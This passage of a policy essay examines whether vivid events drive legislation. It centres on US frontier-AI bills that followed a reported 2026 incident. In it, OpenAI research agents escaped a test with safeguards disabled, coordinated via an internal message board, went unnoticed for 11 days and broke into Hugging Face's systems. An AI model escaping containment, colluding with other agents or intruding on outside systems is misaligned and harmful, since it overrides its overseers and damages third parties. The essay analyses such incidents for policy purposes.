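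The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was also in the works before the news broke. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that had appeared seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would require large developers to publish safety plans, hire auditors every year and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The very largest would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their precautions were adequate.

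The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two further provisions. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. States could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties for frontier AI, a provision aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Members of Congress had already proposed other bills. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Another House bill, proposed on 25 June 2026, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities in their models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report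 Dangerous Activity* (2026).

The sponsors already had proposals ready, as Kingdon would expect, so the two days between disclosure and the new bills are a poor measure of how fast Congress can write a law.

### The autumn session and the hearing

On 6 August Lieu said Congress needed to pass the Kill Switch Act that year. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

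The Senate had no agreed plan either. Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would advance. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect any AI proposal to get a vote soon. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on 15 September. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

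John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried a narrower approach. He planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass a kill switch bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Companies, not the government, would control the switch. In Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026), Kennedy said that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably in the weeks after them.

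On 30 September Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI". Hawley said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety group Apollo Research, told senators, "These are our warning shots", and added that next time "we may not be so lucky". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) also reports a concern from Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, that companies may never disclose many such incidents, so legislators don't know how common they are.

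Hawley argued that companies should pay for damage their AI systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, replied that existing rules on negligence and defective products might allow some claims. Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually requires proof of what a person intended. For deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, Ohm suggested considering strict liability, under which a company must pay even if it was not careless.

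A court may settle part of the question first. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked the court to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and did not seek money. OpenAI said the suit had no merit but acknowledged that the incident was serious.

### The White House and the December bills

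President Donald Trump called fears about AI a hoax in September, but on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also indicates that the administration was in effect already deciding whether companies could release advanced models.

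The executive branch imposed audits while Congress was still debating them, but a president can drop such a policy more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections. On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a new bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By 4 December they had released a draft, the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act.

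All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a marked change from the FRONTIER Act's July version. They differ in how much control the government would have:

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations carrying out the evaluations.
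- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal standards even before a company used them internally.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. It would let regulators limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah. Obernolte, who had led the July version of the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, was not formally a sponsor of the new version.

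By 4 December, none of the three had become law, and Congress does not appear to have enacted any other frontier AI safety bill.

### Would the bills have stopped the attack?

Agents reached the internet on 8 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, about 11 days into a 12-day incident. It began containment on 20 July, so even an instant shutdown switch would have shortened the incident by only about one day. The break-in at Hugging Face had ended a week earlier.

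OpenAI could already stop its tests, but nobody saw a reason to. On 27 June, staff knew that agents were using an internal system as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The AI Kill Switch Act would not have changed that decision.

The act might not have applied to the attack. It excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concluded that the attack would fall outside the act. One could reasonably argue otherwise, because the act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's live systems were not part of one. But the act does not define "other structured testing", so the exclusion could still apply. Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exclusion whenever a model reaches systems outside the test.

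The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) fits the incident better. It counts loss of control as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone is hurt, and its exemption for tests applies only to models that deceive their developers. If OpenAI had treated what it discovered on 5 July as such an incident, its report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in.

That timetable is optimistic. OpenAI's leaders had not grasped the importance of the agents' communications, so they might not have filed a report. Officials who received one might have asked questions, but they could have suspended the model only if they found an imminent risk of a catastrophe. The act defines catastrophe much as California's SB 53 does. An assessor with access to the company's internal systems would have had a better chance of spotting weak containment before the attack.

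The MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would not have covered the model mainly responsible, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also focuses on models intended for the market. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the cause, because its evaluators would work inside the company and test models before internal use. They might have questioned the decision in June to continue.

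This table assumes that each bill was already fully in force:

| Bill | Prevented the attack? | Detected it sooner? | Shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | No | By a day at most |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Possibly, through outside assessors | Possibly, through assessors or an early report | Unlikely |
| MONITOR Act | Unlikely | Possibly, through independent evaluators | Unlikely |
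| SAFE AI Act draft | Possibly, through standards for internal use | Probably, through evaluators on site | Possibly, through an order to halt |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

None of the bills could have taken full effect quickly. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. The July FRONTIER Act would have given officials 180 days just to set up a system for receiving incident reports. Even if Congress had passed it on the day its sponsors introduced it, that deadline would have fallen on 19 January 2027.

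Another bill introduced in July would have made it easier for companies and the government to share information about AI threats. Its sponsors modelled it on an existing law for cyberattacks (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Better sharing might have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations before 20 July, but the attack on Hugging Face was over before either company disclosed anything.

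Mandatory testing could also add to the danger. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of dangerous abilities, with safeguards deliberately switched off. A law that requires more such tests creates more chances for a similar escape unless it also requires companies or government evaluators to contain the models being tested.

Liability would give companies a reason to improve containment while leaving the method to them. Suppose a developer expects to cause one break-in every five years, and each costs the victim $10 million. If the developer has to pay for the damage, preventing these break-ins is worth up to $2 million a year to it. Liability may be enough to deal with ordinary break-ins, but it is a weak incentive to prevent a catastrophe too large for the developer to pay for.

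The most direct remedy is better monitoring of internal tests. OpenAI concluded that the automated safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but it had not been using them in the tests. A rule requiring comparable monitoring whenever a company tests powerful agents would address the failure to notice the problem for 11 days. However, researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

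### Why no law followed

The incident had no obvious victim to campaign for a law. The harm fell on a company, Hugging Face, which lost some data and had to repair its systems. Congress acted within 34 days of the Chatsworth train crash, which killed 25 people. The lack of deaths in the Hugging Face incident probably made it easier for Congress to wait, but a sympathetic victim would not have guaranteed a law. The GUARD Act on AI companions had the support of bereaved parents, and it too was apparently still waiting for a vote in the full Senate.

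Competition with China gave opponents a more specific argument. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would cause the United States to lose its lead. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, replied that China's government tightly restricts the internet and was unlikely to let rogue agents operate freely. Fear of losing a race is a reason to oppose the SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast models improve, but a much weaker reason to oppose a duty to report an incident within 72 hours.

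Trump's opposition mattered more, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers and Republican leaders decided which bills reached the floor. Trump wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The Super Intelligence Force is consistent with that view, since it put pressure on companies without a new law. Even after softening his tone, he told foreign leaders on 19 November that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

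Time would have been short even with a friendlier president. OpenAI disclosed the incident less than four months before the elections. By Fanarraga's count, the average successful bill takes 213 days from introduction to enactment. By 4 December, only 134 days had passed since bills were introduced on 23 July. Those bills would reach 213 days on 21 February 2027, but any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January.

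The lack of a law by then is therefore weak evidence that legislators had ignored the incident. Congress moved much faster after Chatsworth and September 11, but it usually doesn't. Presidential opposition and the calendar are together enough to explain the delay, though nobody can say how much each contributed. The next Congress will help separate their effects, because Democrats will control the agenda while Trump keeps his veto.

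### How much did the incident change?

The effect on Congress of OpenAI's agents leaving their test environment is hard to isolate. Researchers studying mass shootings could compare a state that had one with 49 others, but there is only one Congress, and several other events pushed legislators in the same direction.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces the shift in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presented a bill to monitor self-improving AI as a direct response to the statement.

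The industry warnings of September also make it harder to tell how much the incident influenced Congress. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote about both experts' warnings and developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Three months later he introduced the MONITOR Act. Either the warnings or the incident could have been his main reason, and the incident may also have made the warnings more believable.

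The content of the bills is slightly better evidence of the incident's influence than their number. The SAFE AI Act's rules on internal use and on harm to outsiders match the attack's two most distinctive features, which were that the model was not intended for release and that the target was another company. But the July FRONTIER Act also covered internal use, and its text is dated only one day after OpenAI's disclosure, so its sponsors had probably thought of that danger before they learned of the attack.

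## What the cases share, and what they imply for misuse and loss of control

The table compares the Hugging Face incident with the other eight cases, using one law or set of bills from each, and shows which features tended to accompany a fast law. Time runs from the event, except for Love Canal (from the state's emergency order of August 1978) and Hugging Face (from OpenAI's disclosure).

| Case and law | Deaths or victims | Named victim | Time to first bill | Time to law | Organised opposition | Cost of remedy | Fit with cause |
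|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love Canal: Superfund | About 940 families moved; harm to health disputed | No | Drafting began before the alarm | 28 months | Chemical companies | $1.6 billion over the first five years | Good for old dumps, but cleanups poorly targeted |
| September 11: aviation security act | Almost 3,000 deaths | No | Weeks | 69 days | Little, beyond a dispute over private screeners | About $900 million a year for air marshals alone | Good for cockpit doors, poor for luggage checks |
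| Mass shootings: Florida's 2018 act | 17 deaths | No | Under 23 days | 23 days | Gun-rights groups | Mainly limits on gun buyers | Good for red-flag orders |
| Megan's Law, New Jersey | 1 death | Yes | 13 days | 94 days | Almost none | $3.9 million a year by 2007 | Close for this murder, poor for most abuse |
| Chatsworth: train control | 25 deaths | No | Before the crash | 34 days | Railroads, which later sued | $13.2 billion over 20 years | Exact |
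| Deepfakes: TAKE IT DOWN Act | 9 girls at one school | Yes, as a witness | 8½ months | 19 months | Some free-speech advocates | Low | Good |
| Chatbots: Adam's Law | 1 death | Yes | About a year | 17 months | Industry fought a stricter bill; OpenAI backed this one | Audits and age checks | Plausible, but cause unproved |
| Frontier AI: SB 53 | None | No | No event | No event | Technology trade groups | About $2 million a year for the state | No event to compare |
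| Hugging Face: federal bills | One company | No | 2 days | None by 4 December 2026 | White House and Republican leaders | Potentially high | Mostly poor |

The three fastest laws followed events that each killed at least 17 people at once, and none of those laws was named after a victim. Megan's Law was the fourth fastest and followed a single death. The other laws prompted by harm to one person or a few took much longer: 17 months for Adam's Law, 19 months for the TAKE IT DOWN Act and more than five years for the rear-view camera law.

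How quickly a law passed had little to do with its value for money, as the train control case shows. Advocates had usually worked out at least part of the remedy before the event, as Kingdon would expect, and this is the most consistent feature of the cases.

### Why nine cases can't prove a cause

Eight of the nine cases ended in a law, but most disasters and most bills do not. People remember cases like these because a law followed, so the pattern could come from how the cases were selected.

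Suppose a legislature learns of 50 vivid events and 950 dull problems, and a fifth of each lead to a law. That makes 10 laws after vivid events and 190 after dull problems. A researcher who studies only the 10 will find a vivid event before every law, even though vividness made no difference. To learn whether vividness matters, the researcher also needs the other 990 cases, including the 40 vivid events that led to no law.

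Only the research on mass shootings comes close to that comparison. Luca and colleagues found that a shooting led to more gun bills but found no average rise in laws that tightened restrictions. Florida's 2018 act is in the table because it passed, and it gives a misleading picture of what usually happens. The other eight cases can't show how much difference vividness makes, but they can show how a vivid event might lead to a law and rule out some simple claims, such as that a law needs a death or a named victim.

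### What each mechanism predicts for AI

*Misuse* covers dangers that people may see very differently. Sexual deepfakes are common and rarely fatal, while an attack with a biological weapon made with an AI model's help would be rare but could kill thousands, as could loss of control.

| Mechanism | Sexual deepfakes | AI-assisted biological attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Strong concern, because examples are easy to recall | Neglect until an attack happens | Neglect until a real incident or a familiar story supplies an example |
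| Dread risk | Moderate concern: victims have no control, but few die | Strong concern | Strong concern |
| Unknown risk | Declining concern as people get used to deepfakes | Strong concern | Strong concern |
| Probability neglect | Reaction to the worst cases more than to how common they are | Alarm or dismissal | Alarm or dismissal |

Availability and dread predict opposite reactions to loss of control. If people judge a danger by the examples they can recall, they should have largely ignored this one before July 2026. But an AI system that nobody can stop closely fits the definition of dread risk. It also scores high on unknown risk, since it is new and even specialists disagree about it. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control, and *High impact low probability events* predicts that people will find rare catastrophes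 very threatening for much the same reasons.

Probability neglect, or paying little attention to the odds, is compatible with either supporting or opposing a strict law. Someone who thinks only about the outcome might support the law whether the annual chance of catastrophe were 0.01% or 10%, while someone who rounds small chances down to zero might oppose it at both 0.01% and 1%.

Sunstein describes the second reaction in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a New Republic article written after Hurricane Sandy. People who dislike thinking about a disaster may persuade themselves that it won't happen. Availability can also make them complacent if they recall an earlier warning that proved unnecessary. By that reasoning, each year of AI warnings without a catastrophe could make the next warning less convincing, even if the danger is growing.

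Perceived benefits may also matter. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found a very strong inverse relationship between the benefits and the risks that people saw in an activity. Hardly anyone sees a benefit in software that makes fake nude images of schoolgirls, but many people benefit every day from the models that companies might lose control of. If the relationship holds for AI, the usefulness of these models should reduce people's fear of them, even though they are the more dangerous technology.

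### What would count against the theory

A theory that combines all these mechanisms can explain almost any result. If the public is alarmed about loss of control, the reason is dread. If the public is indifferent, the reason is a lack of examples. Bayes' rule shows why such flexibility is a weakness:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the reaction if the theory is true ÷ chance of the reaction if a rival is true)

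If alarm and indifference each have a 50% chance under both the theory and its rival, neither outcome is evidence for one over the other. If alarm had a 90% chance under a more specific version of the theory and a 30% chance under its rival, alarm would triple the odds in the theory's favour. Indifference would cut those odds to a seventh of what they were, because it would have a 10% chance under the theory and a 70% chance under its rival.

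Researchers can therefore test the mechanisms only one at a time, and only if they commit to a prediction first. Three results would do real damage:

- **Availability:** a widely reported loss-of-control incident leaves people who heard about it no more worried than similar people who did not.
- **Dread:** ratings of dread fail to predict which AI dangers people want governments to regulate, once researchers allow for how likely people think those dangers are.
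- **Probability neglect:** people told at random that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, 1% or 10% offer to pay roughly in proportion to those figures to reduce it.

The natural way to test whether vivid events drive legislation is to repeat the mass-shooting study with school deepfakes, since these cases come to light in different states at different times. If states with heavily reported cases introduced no more deepfake bills in the following year than other states did, that would seriously weaken the claim that vivid events drive such laws.

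### Do stories of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics of extinction warnings fear that they distract people from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none.

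The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, the rated impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, it rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance.

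Participants also rated catastrophes as less likely than present harms, as the availability heuristic would predict, but rated the impact of the two about the same. They presumably think human extinction would be worse than biased software, but a ten-point scale probably can't capture how much worse. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how much people would give up to prevent either.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results don't show what happens to institutions. A person can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a committee has limited time for hearings. California offers some reassurance, since Governor Newsom signed both the frontier AI law and the first companion chatbot law within two weeks.

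### What moves people to act

Worrying about a danger is different from doing something about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly, and those about extinction came last.

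The method forces people to choose among messages, so a message can finish last and still persuade many people. The survey also took place in October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face incident. Still, the result fits the prediction that a danger without examples moves people less. According to the same paper, public searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news of the teenage suicides spread in August 2025.

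Trippenbach and colleagues, who are campaigners as well as researchers, are availability entrepreneurs by Kuran and Sunstein's definition. They recommend publicising vivid present harms to create demand for rules on AI's wider risks, even though they acknowledge that coverage of Adam Raine's death may make such deaths seem more common than they are.

A real incident may persuade people more effectively than a warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, in which participants reacted to messages as they heard them. The messages in the first round quoted warnings from Elon Musk and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. The second round described the Hugging Face incident instead, and both liberals and conservatives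 found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time and published no figures, so the incident may explain only part of the result. Most participants had never heard of the incident, so it can't have done much to alarm the general public by then. In the first round, participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, which suggests that advocates don't need to frighten people to win their support.

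Argument can also change minds, at least among people who choose to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting frontier AI development. The respondents' median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after. Among those new to the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. This resembles the pattern Kousky and colleagues conjectured, in which people react most strongly to a danger they had never considered. But the survey had no comparison group, and an audience that starts at 50% differs greatly from the general public.

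### What the polls show

When asked directly, most Americans say they worry about both misuse of AI and loss of control. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When people had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

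Dread and availability both seem to shape these answers. People fear loss of control when a pollster raises it, which fits dread, but more of them pick misuse, which resembles crimes they already know about. They may also have simply concluded that misuse is more likely, so the answers don't show that either mechanism is at work.

Public concern about AI also predated the Hugging Face incident. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* found that worry about AI in daily life had grown over the years, based on a survey that ended more than three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. In December 2025, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries, including China, India and the United States, to choose between hypothetical regulatory proposals. They generally preferred safety to innovation and public oversight to self-regulation. In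 the Quinnipiac poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The small change is weak evidence that the incident did not have a large effect on opinion, because the question was about daily life and not about runaway agents.

Public demand for AI rules is broad. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation. But about as many thought protecting workers was that important as keeping AI under human control. When Trippenbach and colleagues' organisation surveyed five countries in 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment, so voters can support AI rules in a poll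 and still choose a candidate for other reasons.

### Are deepfake laws just cheaper?

The main rival explanation is that cost and opposition, rather than psychology, decide which laws pass. Deepfake laws punish people whom nobody defends and require platforms to remove some pictures. Frontier AI rules could delay products worth billions of dollars to companies that can afford lobbyists. According to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), AI billionaires including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections and lobbying for light regulation. If this explanation is right, deepfake laws would pass and strict frontier laws would fail even if the public feared both equally.

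The best test is to compare bills that responded to the same event:

| Same event or danger | Lighter measure | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| Teenage suicides, California 2025 | SB 243: signed | AB 1064: vetoed |
| Catastrophic AI risk, California | SB 53: signed in 2025 | SB 1047: vetoed in 2024 |
| Catastrophic AI risk, New York | Amended RAISE Act: law | Original RAISE Act: governor insisted on changes |

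The governor decided on both bills in the first row on the same day, with the same deaths in the news. Their different burdens on companies can explain why one succeeded and the other failed, but vividness can't. The other two rows support the same conclusion, though evidence of AI's dangers was growing between California's two decisions. Public opposition doesn't plausibly explain Congress's caution either. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development, and 9% opposed them.

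Cost explains the timing of these laws less well. A ban on sexual deepfakes would have cost little in 2019, when thousands were already online, but Congress waited until 2025. Community notification cost no more in the month after Megan Kanka's murder than in the month before. Powerful companies also don't always get their way. The railroads didn't after Chatsworth, and some AI companies supported the frontier laws.

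The DEFIANCE Act fits neither account well. It concerns the same vivid harm as the TAKE IT DOWN Act and would cost the government little, yet it has stalled in the House, reportedly because of party rivalry.

On this evidence, vivid events influence when legislators act more than how far they go, which depends more on cost and opposition. A stronger test would record the expected cost, the registered opponents and any recent local incident for every state AI bill, including those that failed. If incidents no longer predicted which bills passed after accounting for cost and opposition, the results would clearly favor the rival explanation that cost and opposition, rather than vivid events, determine which bills pass.

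### Does a disaster have to come first?

People who expect governments to wait for an AI disaster often cite nuclear weapons. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* describes the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and had its own bomb by 1949. Effective treaties came only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the two countries close to war.

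But the Baruch Plan failed after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already been destroyed. The history therefore better supports the claim that a disaster is not enough than the claim that one is necessary. Trippenbach and colleagues use the two cities to make a different point. They argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, could influence opinion because everyone had seen pictures of what a bomb does, while an AI takeover has no such precedent.

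Nuclear accidents had similarly mixed results. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, and the United States tightened its own rules, but no new treaty followed. After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 spread fallout across Europe, governments agreed on two conventions within five months. An existing international agency was ready to draft them, and countries far from the reactor had been affected. The conventions covered warning neighbours and helping after an accident, but did not cover prevention.

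People who think governments can act in time most often cite the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. The United States banned most uses in spray cans in 1978, and governments signed a framework convention in March 1985. Two months later, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits, followed in 1987.

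Strict limits on ozone-depleting chemicals came after the discovery of the ozone hole, so people who think strict laws require a disaster can also cite this case. But the hole was detected through measurements and had no identifiable dead, so at most it shows that governments needed a clear sign of danger. The limits were also much easier to accept because industry could develop substitutes. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent, since a company can't replace its most capable model with a harmless one that does the same work.

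Even without a disaster, American states have already passed laws on loss of control, but those laws mostly require disclosure. It is too early to tell from the Hugging Face incident whether a limited incident could lead to stricter laws, because the next Congress has yet to meet.

Waiting for a warning shot also assumes that one will come, which Yudkowsky and Soares dispute in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI system capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any earlier disaster would involve a weaker system and might be ambiguous. Suppose 70% of catastrophes would follow a recognisable warning, and governments would respond well to half of those warnings. Waiting would then prevent only 35% of the catastrophes.

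People disagree about whether a superintelligent system would give any warning, but the Hugging Face agents did give one. Their clumsiness could mean that dangerous systems fail visibly, or only that these agents were not yet very dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is stronger on how people would respond to a warning. They note that COVID-19 did not lead to a global ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although nobody could rule out a laboratory leak. After September 11, officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks to justify an invasion, though Iraq had not carried them out.

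An AI disaster could misdirect lawmaking in the same way. If a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, legislators might respond with rules about who may use such models. Those rules could reduce misuse while leaving companies free to build systems they can't control.

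## Is lawmaking driven by public fear democratically legitimate?

A law that a legislature passed in a panic is legitimate if people who opposed it can accept it for the usual democratic reason, that their fellow citizens chose it through a fair procedure. Legal validity is a separate question, since courts will enforce such a law. A law can be legitimate in this sense and still waste money, as the train control law did.

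Fear alone does not remove that reason. Fear of a real danger is sensible, and pity or anger motivated many laws whose authority nobody questions. The better objections concern problems that often accompany fear: the public may be wrong about the danger, someone may have deliberately misled them, or legislators may have skipped the debate in which opponents could have replied.

Voters' false beliefs are the weakest reason to deny a law's authority. Voters are always wrong about something, and few laws would survive if that were enough to discredit them. False beliefs do weaken the claim that officials must do what the public demands. Deception and skipped debate are more serious, because they deny opponents a fair chance to change people's minds.

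### Values and blunders

Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that democratic governments "should respond to people's values, not to their blunders". One example of a blunder, from his 2001 essay of nearly the same name, is the belief that no level of exposure to a cancer-causing agent is safe. Many ordinary people agreed with that statement, while toxicologists overwhelmingly disagreed. Sunstein wanted deliberation and expert cost-benefit analysis to filter out demands based on such mistakes.

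The question is difficult because a demand for a law mixes beliefs with values. Suppose people would normally pay $60 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, and a rule removing a chemical from tap water would cost each of them $50 a year.

| What people believe and value | What the rule is worth to each person | Do they want it? |
|---|---|---|
| They think the chemical's yearly risk of death is 1 in 10,000 | $600 | Yes |
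| They know it is 1 in 1,000,000 | $6 | No |
| They know it is 1 in 1,000,000, but care ten times as much about risks imposed without consent | $60 | Yes |

An official who sees only a crowd demanding a rule can't tell whether people are mistaken about the risk or object to having it imposed on them. Sunstein argues that the official should do what people would want if they knew the facts, but nobody can observe that directly. Cost-benefit analysts estimate it from wages and surveys. They usually discard the answers of survey respondents who refuse to put a price on safety, so the method leaves out people who object to pricing it at all.

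### Do fears express values?

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argued in *Fear of Democracy* that Sunstein's filter removes values along with errors. They described *cultural cognition*, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's view of how society should work. People who admire free markets and established authority, for example, tend to think industrial pollution is less dangerous than egalitarians do. If fears express such values, experts who dismiss the fears also dismiss the values. But Kahan and colleagues also suggested, in defence of Sunstein's programme, that expert analysis might keep the law out of divisive fights over whose way of life it endorses.

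In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition results from *bounded rationality*, the limits on people's ability to process information. He wrote that officials must respect values, but that it is "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact".

Dan Kahan spent the next decade testing that reply, as he recounts in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016). In his surveys on climate change, fracking and concealed handguns, people who reason more carefully disagreed more with one another, the opposite of what we should see if cultural disputes came from careless thinking.

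Kahan and his co-authors also ran an experiment with 1,111 Americans. Some participants had to decide from a table like this one whether a skin cream worked:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse | Share that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The participants did not see the last column. The largest number suggests that the cream works, but the percentages show that patients did better without it. Fewer than half of the participants got this right, and those who were good with numbers did best. Other participants saw the same figures as crime rates in cities with and without a ban on concealed handguns. In this version, skill with numbers helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics.

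Later studies only partly support this result. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration policy and reproduced the basic effect, but found no extra polarisation among the most numerate. A large preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) also failed to show that numerate people are more prone to this bias. Politics probably affects how people read evidence, but it is doubtful that better reasoners are more biased.

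Kahan's theory also applies to only some dangers. Americans do not divide along cultural lines over artificial sweeteners or radiation from mobile phones. On such subjects, people who know more science tend to agree with experts whatever their politics, as Sunstein would expect.

Sunstein's principle still holds even where Kahan is right about the psychology, because someone who misreads a table for political reasons has still misread it. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) maintained that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular views of risk as irrational. But they conceded that if they had seemed to say democracy must respect every culturally grounded belief, however wrong, they had overstated their position.

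Some people would want to ban a chemical even after accepting that it was harmless, perhaps because they dislike the industry that makes it. They are entitled to argue for a ban, but they should state their real reason, rather than a claim about safety, so that opponents can answer it. Sunstein's filter is least useful when scientists are unsure. If the evidence fits both a large risk and a small one, experts can state the range, but how cautious to be is a question of values.

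### What death tolls leave out

The psychologist Paul Slovic made a different case for listening to the public. He argued that experts focus on expected deaths, while ordinary people also ask whether those at risk consented, whether the burden is shared fairly, and whether it falls on future generations. One hazard can therefore be less acceptable than another that kills just as often. Slovic called the public's way of judging risk a "rival rationality" that experts should respect.

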